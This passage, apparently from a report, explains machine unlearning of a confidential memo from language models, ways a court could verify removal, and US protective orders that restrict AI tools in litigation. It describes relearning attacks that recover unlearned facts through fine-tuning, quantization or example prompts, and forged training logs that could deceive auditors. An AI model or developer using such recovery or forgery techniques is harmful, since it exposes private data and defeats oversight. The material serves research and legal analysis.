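Nobody can compute how much information about the unlearned facts remains in a real model's weights, so Deeb and Roger estimated it with an attack. They collected facts that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the years of unconnected events, and applied unlearning to all of them. They then fine-tuned the model on 628 of these facts and asked it about 157 others. Fine-tuning could not have taught it the other 157, so correct answers must have come from information still in the weights.

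The tests used Llama 3 with 8 billion weights and three unlearning methods: gradient ascent combined with training on material to keep, RMU, and training on wrong answers. For facts learned in the original training, the attack restored at least 88% of the accuracy that the original model reached after the same fine-tuning. Stronger unlearning hardly helped. In one test with RMU, the researchers increased its strength until the model's score on knowledge it was meant to keep had dropped to 25%, and the attack still recovered the years the model was meant to forget.

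The researchers also checked that the attack could find information they knew was there. They trained half of a model's layers on invented birthdays, then trained only the other half to hide them. Accuracy on the hidden birthdays fell to 35%, and the attack brought it back to 83%. A failed attack would not prove that the information was gone, because if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model, uncovering some facts might not uncover the others.

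These results are from 2024 and involve methods that researchers have since improved. The attack itself remains a common test.

**Lowering the precision.** Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that quantization, the routine step of storing weights with less precision, can bring back unlearned information without any attack on the model. After unlearning with methods that also protect the rest of the model, an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge remained at full precision, and 83% remained when the weights were stored in 4 bits each.

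Rounding explains the return. Quantization replaces each weight w by

Q(w) = Δ × round(w/Δ)

where Δ is the gap between two allowed values. Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8. With 4 bits Δ is 0.1, so a weight of 0.52 becomes 0.5. If unlearning had moved that weight to 0.53, it also becomes 0.5, and the change has disappeared. *QUAIL* (2026) gives the general condition: a change smaller than half of Δ is likely to leave the weight in the same rounding interval. Unlearning makes small changes on purpose, to avoid damaging the model. The benchmarks typically use steps of about 0.00001 or less, while Meta trained the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with steps of up to 0.0003.

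Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger steps, aimed only at the parts of the model that mattered most for the unwanted material. This reduced how much could be recovered, but the results depended heavily on the settings. Their test measures whether the changes survive a routine operation. It doesn't search for information hidden in other ways, so a model can pass it and still fail the fine-tuning attack.

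**Private data in 2026.** In *PrivUn*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested 19 approximate methods on personal details from the Enron emails. They fine-tuned a model with 3 billion weights on the emails and on news articles, then tried to make it forget the emails. They asked for people's details with a plain question, with a question that included examples of the kind of answer they wanted, and with a question after fine-tuning the model again on 50 samples. The table gives the share of the targeted details that the model returned. The last column scores how well the model still answered questions about the news articles (higher is better).

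| Model | Plain question | With examples | After fine-tuning | News score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 14.5% | 29.9% | 60.6% | 27.4 |
| Trained without the emails | 0.0% | 5.0% | 13.1% | 26.7 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.5% | 0.5% | 54.3% | 26.7 |
| NPO | 0.5% | 0.2% | 56.8% | 23.8 |
| Direct preference optimization | 0.0% | 30.6% | 66.0% | 10.0 |
| RMU | 0.0% | 0.0% | 18.3% | 8.4 |

Direct preference optimization trains the model to prefer a substitute answer, such as an apology for not knowing. It appeared to work perfectly when the model was asked a plain question, but adding a few examples to the prompt brought back as many details as before unlearning. Some other methods made the leakage worse, including one that trained the model on shuffled answers and raised the leak rate for plain questions to 41%.

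The other rows should be compared with the second, where a model that never trained on the emails in this experiment still returned 13% after fine-tuning, perhaps because many company addresses follow a pattern. RMU came close to that figure, but its news score fell by more than two thirds.

Chen and colleagues call the general problem shallow forgetting. When they compared the model layer by layer before and after unlearning, most methods had changed mainly the last layers and left the middle ones almost unchanged. Zhang, Xia and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in experiments on images and text. They also gave the first proof of a limit on how much a small change to the weights can bring back after certified unlearning.

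The two studies of fine-tuned information disagree on how much can be recovered after unlearning. Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on random birthdays and then applied unlearning. Their attack recovered less than 35% for two of the three methods, little better than guessing on four-option questions. Chen and colleagues recovered over half for most methods. The gap could arise because random birthdays have no pattern, or because Enron's emails may have been in the general model's original training data. A law firm that fine-tuned a model on its files should not assume that the memo will be easy to erase.

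### When outsiders cannot touch the weights

Most of these recoveries require changing the weights. The first two columns of the table apply to a stranger who can only type prompts into a closed chatbot, and there gradient ascent and NPO kept the leak below 1%. That may be enough to protect the boiler company from casual users, but it is weaker protection against determined ones because, as Deeb and Roger point out, no tester can try every trick that gets around a model's training.

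A provider can also let customers fine-tune its model without seeing the weights. Chen and colleagues note that an attacker could use such a service to recover private data. The attacker would need suitable text to fine-tune on, though not necessarily the memo. If the developer unlearned many documents in one operation, people who hold some of the others might be able to undo the unlearning of the memo by fine-tuning on theirs, which is how Deeb and Roger's attack worked.

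The provider may accidentally bring the memo back by quantizing the model to save money or by continuing to train it on new data. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated tasks undid unlearning. A test on the day of the unlearning is therefore weak evidence about the version customers use three months later, and the provider would have to repeat it after every update.

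For open-weight models none of these distinctions matter, because anyone can fine-tune a copy. They also matter less if an order requires the developer to remove the memo from the weights, because a successful recovery then shows that the developer has not complied, no matter who can perform it. Deeb and Roger concede that safety does not always require removing information, and that making it hard enough to reach may suffice. They prefer removal as the goal because "hard enough" is difficult to measure.

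### Methods that resist recovery better

Researchers who develop unlearning methods reply that the failures have a cause and that they are fixing it. Xiao and colleagues looked at the activations of Llama 3.1, again the version with 8 billion weights, while it processed the material to forget. These vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share. Ordinary unlearning changes the model along those directions, and fine-tuning on any related text pushes it back along them, often undoing more than 90% of the change. In their simplified analysis, the share of a change that fine-tuning reverses is about

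1 − exp(−c × σ² × T)

where σ² is how much the activations vary along that direction, T is the number of fine-tuning steps and c is a constant. A direction with a hundredth of the variance takes a hundred times as many steps to reverse.

Their method, Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), subtracts the shared directions from the activations before computing what to change, so the changes are mostly along the other directions. They combined it with CIR, an earlier technique from 2025 that filters the shared directions out of the gradient. They then repeated the attack Deeb and Roger designed. The table shows accuracy on four-option multiple-choice questions, where guessing scores 25%. The first two sets come from a benchmark of dangerous knowledge about biology and hacking, and the third covers the years of 20th-century events.

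| Questions | Original model | Base method, before → after attack | With CIR and MCU, before → after attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 64.0% | 29.9% → 58.8% | 22.8% → 26.4% |
| Hacking | 57.6% | 27.3% → 55.8% | 25.9% → 31.6% |
| Years | 68.4% | 27.0% → 51.5% | 25.9% → 30.9% |

The improved model also kept its general knowledge after biology unlearning, scoring 64.5% on a broad test, compared with 65.1% for the original model and 58.7% after unlearning with the base method. Much of the gain came from the older technique, CIR. On the biology questions, CIR without MCU held accuracy after the attack to 29.7%, while MCU without CIR hardly helped. MCU contributed more on the hacking questions, where it lowered accuracy after the attack from 37.2% to 31.6%. The improvement also appeared on models from two other families.

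These are large gains in two years, but they show resistance to one kind of attack, with a limited amount of fine-tuning. Xiao and colleagues did not test whether quantization or cleverly worded prompts would bring the knowledge back, and they warn developers against treating robust unlearning as a complete guarantee. They tested the method on facts about public subjects, so how it would handle one private document is unknown.

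Older methods also cope poorly with repeated requests to forget. *BLADE* (Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee, 2026) reports a method that stayed stable when it had to forget four times as much text, and when it was applied four times in a row. The strongest competing method collapsed in both tests. On the *Harry Potter* novels, BLADE reduced the benchmark's measure of word-for-word recall to zero. It stops training the model to forget a token once the model is uncertain enough about it, and after each step it repairs the knowledge the model should keep.

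BLADE does all this without changing the original weights. It trains an adapter, a small set of extra numbers (about 0.2% of the model) that the software adds to the weights when the model runs. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues consider this an advantage because a developer can easily correct mistakes by switching the adapter off, which leaves the original model intact. For the boiler company it is a disadvantage, because the memo's influence remains in the original file and anyone who holds that file can run the model without the adapter. BLADE is therefore suppression by the definitions above, however well it performs.

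### Facts that survive the document

Even full retraining removes only the documents the developer deleted. The engineer's name may also appear in a trade magazine, a patent or a court filing, and the new model will learn it from there. Bogen and colleagues illustrate this with CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on pictures under permissive licences. Its training data contained no unlicensed images of Mickey Mouse but included people's own holiday photographs with Mickey in them, and the model produces a recognisable Mickey when prompted for one.

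A model may also work out a fact that no document contained. A model trained on the records of thousands of patients who consented may infer the illness of someone who did not, if a user types in that person's age, address and habits. Similarly, a model trained on many reports of boiler lawsuits might estimate the value of this one and come close to the lawyer's figure. Without a record of the training data, nobody could tell whether the model had estimated the figure or reproduced it from a document it was trained on.

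Deeb and Roger therefore limited their definition of removal to facts that are practically impossible to guess from everything else the model has learned. A passage in the lawyer's own wording and an account number that appears nowhere else both qualify, but the boiler's design fault does not if customers have been complaining about it online.

Users can also put the information back themselves. Anyone who has the memo, including the opposing lawyer who first uploaded it, can add all or part of it to a chat, and the model will reason about it as though it had never been removed. Changing the weights can't prevent this, because the information arrives with the prompt.

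## How could a court check that information has been removed?

Suppose the developer tells the court that it has removed the memo from its model. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of ways to verify unlearning, describes three parties to such a claim: the data owner who asked for removal, the provider who says the model has forgotten the data, and an auditor who checks. The auditor needs more than the extraction and recovery tests, because they can prove that information remains in the model but cannot prove that all of it has been removed.

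### Why the weights alone cannot prove it

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argued in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* that the auditor cannot prove the memo was removed by comparing the weights with those of a model that never trained on it. Their reason was that training can reach the same weights with or without a given document.

Only the average gradient of a batch changes the weights, and two batches with no document in common can have almost the same average, just as two groups of strangers can have the same average height. If the memo was in one batch, the developer can look for another batch, without the memo, that would have changed the weights in practically the same way. The existing weights, though unchanged, are then a possible result of training without the memo.

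A training log does not automatically solve this. Such a log records the weights at each step and the documents in each batch. The auditor repeats a step and accepts it if

‖recorded next weights − recomputed next weights‖ ≤ ε

where ‖ ‖ is the distance between the two sets of weights and ε is a small allowance for rounding differences between computers. A dishonest developer can swap the memo's batch for its lookalike and leave the rest of the log alone. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small model that reads handwritten digits. With batches of 1,000 images, their forged steps missed the real ones by only about 0.000001. They concluded that an auditor has to examine the procedure, checking both that it can remove a document's influence and that the provider really ran it.

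*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that a model owner could use a forged log to deny ever having trained on a document.

Later work makes forgery look harder. In *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024) measured how much the result varies when someone honestly repeats a training step. Existing forgeries produced errors much larger than this variation, often by several orders of magnitude, so an auditor who set the allowed error ε at the level of ordinary noise would catch them. Suliman and colleagues also discuss a stricter proposal to allow no error at all, since the same hardware and software should give the same result, but they consider it unrealistic as a general rule because the original machines may no longer be available.

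Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, approached the question mathematically. They proved that, under certain assumptions, the share of possible data points that could stand in for a given one shrinks roughly as

ε^((d − r)/2)

where d is the number of values that describe a data point and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. A forger would therefore need very unusual data, which a statistical comparison with ordinary training data could expose.

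Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, showed that a dishonest provider can pass even strict checks of its retraining log and still keep some of what the model learned from the deleted data. So the court would have to control how the provider carries out the retraining as well as read the log afterwards.

### Proof without opening the files

Developers guard their weights and data, so they may refuse to let an auditor repeat their training steps. A zero-knowledge proof is a cryptographic way to show that a calculation gave a certain result without revealing its private inputs. *zkUnlearner* (2025) applies these proofs to unlearning and is designed to resist forged steps. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), such systems can certify every step of a training run or only some property of the finished model.

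Certifying every step of a large model's training takes too long. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier system that needed about 15 minutes of computation to prove one training step of a modest image model. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months.

One method certifies the finished model. The developer first commits to one set of weights, in a way that would expose any later substitution. The auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well the committed model predicts it. For the main operations of a model with 13 billion weights, the proof took 131 seconds. The proof doesn't show how the model came to have those weights. The court would also need to know that customers are using the committed model, and the auditor would have to send the memo's text to the developer.

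### Testing whether the memo was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular document. It relies on the fact that a model usually predicts text a little better after training on it. Some text, such as a standard contract clause, is easy to predict even without training on it, so the stronger tests compare the model with a reference model that did not train on the document. A test's true-positive rate is the share of trained-on documents that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of other documents that it flags by mistake.

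Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 reference models with 10 million to 1 billion weights to test whether a document was in a model's training data. They scored the test by how often it ranked a random document from the training data above a random document from outside it, so guessing scores 0.5. Under typical training conditions, the score stayed below 0.7 for every size of model and was 0.553 for the largest. They also found no correlation between a document's score on this test and how easily they could extract it from the model. A memo could therefore pass a membership test for removal and still fail an extraction test, or the reverse.

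Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a cleaner experiment on OLMo 2 1B, an open model with 1 billion weights from the Allen Institute for AI. They matched documents in pairs by source, length and difficulty, and randomly chose one from each pair. They then repeated an official training stage of 50 billion tokens, replacing some of the text with the chosen documents. As a reference, they used the institute's own run, which had the same data in the same order apart from the replacements.

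A single exposure left a real but small trace. In 85% of the pairs, the model's predictions improved more for the inserted document than for its partner. This was a poor test of individual documents, with a true-positive rate of 3.8% at a false-positive rate of 1%, or 8.8% with a better statistic. Without a reference model, no method exceeded 1.6%. Repetition made detection much easier. For scientific papers, the true-positive rate rose from 6% with one copy to 14% with two, 41% with four and 79% with eight, though these figures rest on only about 100 pairs each.

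When the researchers set a separate threshold for each source, the test caught 52% of short posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5% of scientific papers. Training on scientific papers also made it easier for the model to predict similar papers that it had never trained on. This effect was nearly twice as large as the effect of training on a particular paper. Filings from other boiler lawsuits could likewise make the memo easier to predict, even if the model had never trained on it.

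**What a positive result is worth.** Take a test with a true-positive rate of 5% and a false-positive rate of 1%, and suppose that the other evidence gives a 10% chance that the developer trained on the memo. In 1,000 such cases, the memo was in the training data in 100, and the test flags 5 of them. It also flags 9 of the other 900. The chance that a flagged memo was in the data is therefore

(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

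The result more than triples the probability that the developer trained on the memo, but it is still more likely that the developer never did. If the starting probability were 50%, the same result would raise it to 83%, and if it were 1%, to about 5%.

A negative result lowers the probability only from 10% to about 9.6%, because the test misses 95 of every 100 documents the model was trained on. A negative membership test is therefore almost no evidence that a developer has removed the information.

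The calculation assumes that the 1% false-positive rate is correct. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that nobody can establish this rate for a commercial model, because it depends on how the model would have behaved without the document, and an outsider can't train a version without it. Testing newer documents doesn't solve the problem, since they differ from older ones in subject and wording. Banaei and colleagues' results weaken this objection somewhat. They found that a reference model trained from the same recipe with the data in a different order worked nearly as well as the exact one, and a court could order a provider to supply such a model if it had one.

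Zhang, Das and colleagues accept extraction as sound evidence, along with two kinds of mark that an owner adds to documents in advance, one of which is a random string. If the boiler company had printed a random nine-digit reference number on the memo, its expert could compare the probability the model assigns to that number with the probabilities it assigns to 999 random alternatives. A model that had not trained on the memo would rank the real number first only once in 1,000 times. The method doesn't help with documents that the company never marked, and a number that appeared only once in training may have too little effect on the model to detect.

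Groups of documents are much easier to test than single documents. Banaei and colleagues calculate that 13 matched pairs give an 80% chance of detecting training on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. If the other side uploaded the company's whole production, the company could test the set if it had similar documents that never left its files.

### Comparing the kinds of proof

| Evidence | What it shows | Who must give access | How it can mislead |
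|---|---|---|---|
| A party's certificate | What the signer did with copies under their control | Nobody else | The signer may know nothing about the provider's copies |
| The provider's deletion log | When the provider deleted a stored chat or file | The provider | It may omit copies in datasets or copies detached from the account |
| Dataset and training-run records | Whether the memo's text was in the data for a given run | The provider | Records may be incomplete or forged, and a text search can miss paraphrases |
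| Extraction by a neutral expert | That the weights still hold a passage, if it comes out | The provider, or nobody for an open-weight model | Finding nothing proves little, and filters can hide what remains |
| Comparison with a retrained model | Whether the model treats the memo as a model without it would | The provider, which has the data and the training recipe | The retraining data may still contain a copy, and results vary by chance |

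A certificate of deletion is easy to provide, and a false one exposes the signer to penalties. But the lawyer who uploaded the memo can swear only that he deleted it from his own files and account, and one litigant was unable to certify that his provider had deleted the material.

The dataset records deserve the most effort. Banaei and colleagues searched all 8.3 tebibytes of OLMo's published training data for overlaps of 40 words or more with their test documents, and replaced 156 documents that matched. A commercial developer could run the same search for the memo under a neutral expert's supervision. The expert should also search for the engineer's name and the lawyer's figures, to catch paraphrases. If the memo is not in the data for any run, and the records of those runs are sound, the court does not need to test the weights.

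Extraction is the best evidence that the memo remains. It may matter even more in copyright cases, where Lemley and Cooper (*Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, 2026) expect courts to ask how easy it is to get a work out of a model. The expert should test a copy of the model itself rather than the public chatbot. Zhou, Zhu and Liu (*Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, 2026) found that image classifiers could pass output tests even though their internal processing was essentially unchanged. Comparing the activations of the old and new models exposed nearly all of these cases.

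That comparison requires the old model, so the court may have to let someone securely store the weights it wants destroyed until the expert has finished.

The most direct check is to compare the model with one retrained without the information, but a developer that has already paid for full retraining can use the retrained model instead. The comparison is more useful for testing a cheaper unlearning method, or for a small model that a law firm fine-tuned on its own files.

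### Who should have to prove it?

Normally the party that makes a claim has to prove it. Here the company would have to prove what happened inside the developer's systems, and the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

In December 2025 French Senator Laure Darcos introduced a bill that would shift the burden of proof in copyright cases by presuming that AI providers had used protected works. Truth on the Market's *C’est Presumé* explains that a plausible indication of use would trigger the presumption, and the provider would then have to prove that it had not used the work. According to Dreyfus' *How could the presumption of use of cultural content by AI providers* (2026), the bill changes the rules of evidence and creates no new right. The Senate adopted it on 8 April 2026, but ActuIA's *Darcos Bill Dismissed in the Assembly* reports that the National Assembly's group leaders left it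 off the June agenda. The EU's AI Act already requires providers to be transparent about their training datasets, but it does not reverse the burden of proof.

Critics say such a rule demands the impossible. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece from November, objects that providers would have to prove a negative, which could multiply lawsuits and penalise French AI companies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, opposes a Californian bill that would make developers list the registered copyrighted works they train on. The group's Joe Mullin argued on Techdirt in June 2026 that the necessary information often does not exist and that the bill would entrench the largest companies.

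The objection is right about weights but weaker about datasets. If Thudi and colleagues are right, no developer could prove from the weights alone that they carry no trace of the memo, so a court that required such proof would be deciding the case by setting a burden the developer could not meet. Searching a dataset for one known document is an ordinary task, and it doesn't require a list of every copyright owner on the internet, the requirement that makes the Californian bill hard to obey. The developer also received the memo through its own service, and an upload is easier to trace than a page copied from the web.

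A workable rule would split the burden of proof between the company and the developer. The company would first have to show some reason to suspect that the memo was used in training, such as the date of the upload and an account setting that allowed training. The developer would then have to show which training runs could have included that chat, and what it did to keep the memo out or to retrain without it. If the developer had kept no records, the court could count the missing records against it. That would be harsh on a small developer that never expected to need such records, so courts would have to make clear in advance which ones they expect.

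## Do protective orders still protect documents when the other side uses AI?

A protective order in the boiler company's case would forbid the customer's lawyer to show confidential documents to outsiders, and would require him to return or destroy them when the case ends. Both duties apply whatever software he uses. Giving a document to a chatbot can breach the ban on showing it to outsiders, and may leave him unable to return or destroy it. Since 2025, several US judges have responded by restricting which AI tools a party may use on the other side's documents.

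### What a protective order requires

Rule 26(c) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure allows a judge, for good cause, to issue an order protecting people in discovery from annoyance, embarrassment, oppression, or undue burden or expense. The parties often agree on the wording of the order, and the judge signs it. The *Guidelines for Agreed Protective Orders* from the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas tell parties to give specific facts that justify the protection and to name narrow categories of documents, such as medical records or tax returns. The court also publishes a form order that parties can adapt.

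The form's standard return-or-destroy clause gives a party a fixed number of days after the case and any appeals end to return or destroy every document the other side marked confidential. The clause also covers copies, including extracts, summaries and descriptions that contain the confidential information, so it would apply to the chatbot's summary of the memo.

The clause never required the return of every document. It does not apply to documents filed or offered in evidence without restriction, and the parties may agree to exclude emails, deposition transcripts and expert reports. Lawyers may keep their own notes and analysis if these do not repeat large parts of a document word for word. The duty of confidentiality still covers everything that is kept, and the court can enforce it because the copies are mostly held by the parties and their lawyers.

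An AI provider is usually not a party to the case, and the Kansas guidelines state that a court cannot order a non-party to obey a protective order. Outsiders who need to see the documents, such as expert witnesses, first sign a form agreeing to follow the order. The AI provider usually has not signed this form when a lawyer pastes a protected memo into its chatbot.

### A complete ban

The simplest response is to keep confidential documents out of AI tools altogether. In *Fiorito v. Metropolitan Council*, the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota barred both sides on 1 July 2025 from giving confidential data to any generative AI platform. Michael Fiorito was suing a regional government body without a lawyer. Magistrate Judge Dulce Foster gave no separate reasons for the ban, and Fiorito had not objected to the text the other side proposed.

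The order gives each party 60 days after the case ends to return or destroy the documents and confirm that it has done so. However, a lawyer may keep one complete set for six years to defend against malpractice claims. If a document reaches someone who should not have it, the parties must make reasonable efforts to retrieve it.

The order also defines electronic information as destroyed if nobody can access it without a forensic expert's special tools or techniques. This definition works for a hard disk, where a laboratory can sometimes recover a deleted file, but it fits a trained model poorly. The model might reproduce a passage of the memo in response to one ordinary prompt, only after thousands of automated attempts, or only after fine-tuning. The customer's lawyer could argue that thousands of attempts and fine-tuning are forensic techniques, and that the memo therefore counts as destroyed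 even though the weights still hold it.

In *4 Emerging Approaches To AI Protective Order Language*, the litigator Joel Bush (2026) points out that almost nobody could break the ban unknowingly, since there is no contract to read and no exception to misjudge. But the ban treats a secure service that deletes everything on request the same as a free chatbot.

Bush also describes two 2025 criminal cases in the Western District of Washington where the orders used a narrower test. These orders barred anyone from loading protected material into an AI tool if someone who had not explicitly agreed to follow the order kept rights to the data. That would close the gap left by non-parties, but Bush expects few commercial providers to accept the terms of an order in a single case.

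### The "practically impossible" argument

In March 2026 a judge went further and restricted the use of AI on documents that nobody had marked confidential. In *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals*, a federal court in Kansas was hearing claims by people who live within three miles of a chemical plant in Kansas City and say its emissions injured them. The existing protective order already set conditions for using AI on confidential documents. A party had to notify the others so that they could object. It also had to work in a secure environment and delete the documents from the tool at the end of the case. It could train an AI tool on confidential information only if the tool was used solely for this lawsuit.

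The last condition would make a recall possible even for weights. If a model serves only one case, the parties can destroy the whole model without having to separate out the documents. Bush warns that this becomes impractical if a firm has trained one tool on several clients' documents.

The court and the parties distinguished open AI tools, whose providers may keep what users enter and train on it, from closed tools, whose providers agree by contract not to. The chemical companies asked Magistrate Judge Angel Mitchell to bar the use of open tools on anything either side produced in discovery. They argued that because open tools use submitted data to keep improving, it would be "practically impossible" to claw back a document that turned out to be privileged, or to delete the documents when the case ended.

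This argument supports extending the rule to unmarked documents, because parties sometimes fail to mark confidential ones. If the boiler company had not noticed what the memo was, nobody would have stamped it "confidential", and a rule covering only documents marked confidential would not have stopped the upload.

The residents called the argument speculative. The companies had filed no affidavit from a cybersecurity expert and given no examples of documents that would cause trouble. The residents also said that uploading a non-confidential document did no more harm than posting it on a website, which the order allowed. But they never directly disputed that the data would be irretrievable, and Mitchell counted that against them when she granted the motion on 25 March.

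She had other reasons too. The companies belong to an industry that the US government treats as critical infrastructure, and European privacy law covers two of them. Their employees and correspondents had not consented to having their data put into a public AI tool. She also thought a company would disclose less if its opponent could put every page into such a tool, perhaps by withholding borderline documents or redacting more text. She based her finding of good cause on the risks in this particular case, and Bush thinks a lawyer who demanded the same terms in an ordinary contract dispute might look obstructive.

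The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how AI tools work. The court based its finding of impossibility on an assertion that the other side did not answer, and the opinion does not specify the AI product, type of account or privacy setting, which determine whether the assertion is true.

### Where the claim holds

Whether the companies were right depends on which of the five places the memo has reached.

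It is mostly wrong about **prompts and logs**. The table gives the terms for five services. The ChatGPT terms come from OpenAI, including its *Data usage for consumer services FAQ*. The terms for consumer Claude accounts come from Anthropic, and those for Google's Gemini come from Notebookcheck, a technology site that quotes Google's privacy pages. The last row, for businesses that connect their own software to Claude, comes from Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*.

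| Service | How long the provider keeps a chat | When it may keep the chat longer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, ordinary chat | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | It has already separated the chat from the account, or has security or legal reasons |
| ChatGPT, temporary chat | Up to 30 days | The user saves the chat, which turns it into an ordinary one |
| Claude, consumer account | Until the user deletes it, then up to 30 days | 2 years if its systems flag the chat as misuse, 5 years if the user sent feedback, and up to 5 years without identifying details if the user allows training |
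| Gemini, consumer account | Until the user or an automatic timer deletes it, or 72 hours if the user has turned off stored activity | Up to 3 years if human reviewers have seen the chat |
| Claude, business connection | Up to 30 days | It needs the chat to enforce its usage rules or obey the law |

The customer's lawyer could usually have the memo deleted from the logs within a month. The exceptions matter more for the boiler company than for most users, because a chat separated from the lawyer's account may still contain the engineer's name and the estimate of the case's value.

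For **training datasets**, the claim is partly right, since users can opt out of training, and deleting a chat in time keeps it out of later training runs. But the terms can change. Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* (2025) gave existing users until 8 October 2025 to choose whether to allow training, and extended storage to five years for those who allowed it. The new terms covered old chats that a user resumed, so a lawyer who allowed training and reopened a chat containing the memo could have brought the memo under those terms.

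The companies were right that once a developer has trained a model on the memo, nobody can take the document back from the weights or from models derived from them. But that does not show that anyone else could read it, since a model rarely reproduces a document that it saw only once.

A protective order's return-or-destroy clause still covers chatbot outputs that people have kept, such as a summary in the lawyer's own files, just as it covers any other copy.

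Taken literally, the companies' argument therefore holds for two of the five places, and only after training. Mitchell's result is easier to defend than their argument. Nobody can tell when an upload happens whether the provider will later select the chat, and the opposing party would probably never find out. Good cause is a flexible standard that does not require certainty, so a judge may reasonably step in before the upload, when a rule can still work. An expert's affidavit could have narrowed the dispute by stating which service the residents wanted to use, whether its provider could train on their account, and how long it kept the logs.

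### When another court stops the deletion

Court orders also override the terms in the table, and the largest example came from lawsuits that did not involve most of the affected users. Newspapers suing OpenAI for copyright infringement wanted ChatGPT's outputs as evidence. According to *In re OpenAI, Inc., Copyright Infringement Litigation* (Wang, 2025), the judge at first refused to make OpenAI keep everything. In January she asked whether the company could instead separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. By May OpenAI had still not said that it would do so without a court order. On 13 May 2025 she ordered it to preserve and separate all output logs that it would otherwise delete, even when a user or a privacy law required the deletion.

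According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team accounts, along with most businesses that connected their own software to OpenAI's models. It did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. It also did not affect businesses with a zero-retention agreement, because OpenAI never stored their prompts or the answers.

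This list does not match the division between open and closed tools. OpenAI does not train on business data by default, but its ordinary business customers could not get their logs deleted while the order was in force. A small law firm could therefore have chosen a service that never trained on its documents and still have been unable to meet a 60-day deadline for destroying them.

OpenAI appealed to the district judge, Sidney Stein, who upheld the order in June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he reasoned that it was a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

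The newspapers and OpenAI later agreed to end the duty for new chats, and the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) released OpenAI from it as of 26 September. The company still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, except those from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. It also agreed to keep preserving chats from accounts linked to websites the newspapers had named. In October OpenAI said that a small legal and security team held the remaining logs and could use them only to meet legal obligations.

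If the customer's lawyer had uploaded the memo from Kansas in June 2025 and deleted the chat in July, a copy of the output could therefore have survived for months afterward. Even after doing everything in his power, he could not truthfully have certified that no copy remained.

Stored chats may also go to other litigants. Later in the same litigation, a court ordered OpenAI to give the newspapers 20 million ChatGPT logs. In its *Memorandum of Law* (2025), filed in December, OpenAI objected that this would be among the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered by a US district court. The judge had considered the users' privacy concerns sincere but not strong enough to prevent the transfer.

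### Conditions in the provider's contract

Five days after the *Jeffries* ruling, a magistrate judge in Colorado tried to deal with the AI provider through the provider's contract with the user. Archie Morgan, representing himself, was suing his former employer for discrimination, and both sides were apparently using AI. In *Morgan v. V2X, Inc*, Dominguez Braswell (2026) rejected the wording each side proposed.

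Morgan wanted to allow any AI tool that ran in a "secure, closed-circuit environment" and whose terms ruled out training and human review. The judge thought the secure-environment requirement dealt with hackers but did too little to address what the provider itself might do with the data, and that the other requirements were too narrow and vague. She thought V2X had based its wording on its own contracts with AI companies.

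Under the clause she wrote instead, a party may put confidential information into an AI tool only if the provider's contract

- forbids it to store or use inputs to train or improve its model,
- forbids it to disclose inputs to third parties, unless the service cannot run without them and they accept equally strict duties, and
- lets the user remove or delete all the confidential information on request.

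The party must also keep written proof of these terms. The ban on training keeps documents out of datasets, weights and derived models, where recall is hard or impossible. The right to deletion covers logs, where recall usually works. Bush considers this approach the best starting point for ordinary commercial cases because business contracts for AI services often already include such promises.

Even with a contract, the provider may have to keep a log if another court orders it to, as OpenAI had to. The boiler company would not be a party to the contract, so if the provider broke its promise, the company would normally have to act through the court or the customer's lawyer.

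The ruling also dealt with documents that Morgan seemed to have uploaded already. The judge gave him ten days to name every AI platform he had given confidential information to, and gave V2X ten more days to say whether it wanted any action taken. Morgan had argued that the choice of tool would reveal his legal strategy, but he could not explain how. The judge noted that the old order, which did not mention AI, may already have forbidden such uploads because it barred disclosure of any kind. Naming the provider is a modest remedy, but V2X needed the name to ask for a deletion.

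Other judges have left their standard orders unchanged. EDRM (2026), an organisation for specialists in electronic discovery, reports that a court in Northern California declined for now to amend its model order to address AI. The magistrate judge's standing order nevertheless warns that the owner of a public AI tool may keep or even own what people type into it.

### An AI agent with access to a folder

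All these orders assume that someone decides to submit a document. An AI agent carrying out a task can open files on a user's computer by itself. In *Airbnb v. Tillman*, on 2 December 2026, Jennifer Wieland, a magistrate judge in Kansas, decided that giving an agent this access also counts as submission (Robinson, 2026, *Kansas court says an AI agent's folder access was submission*).

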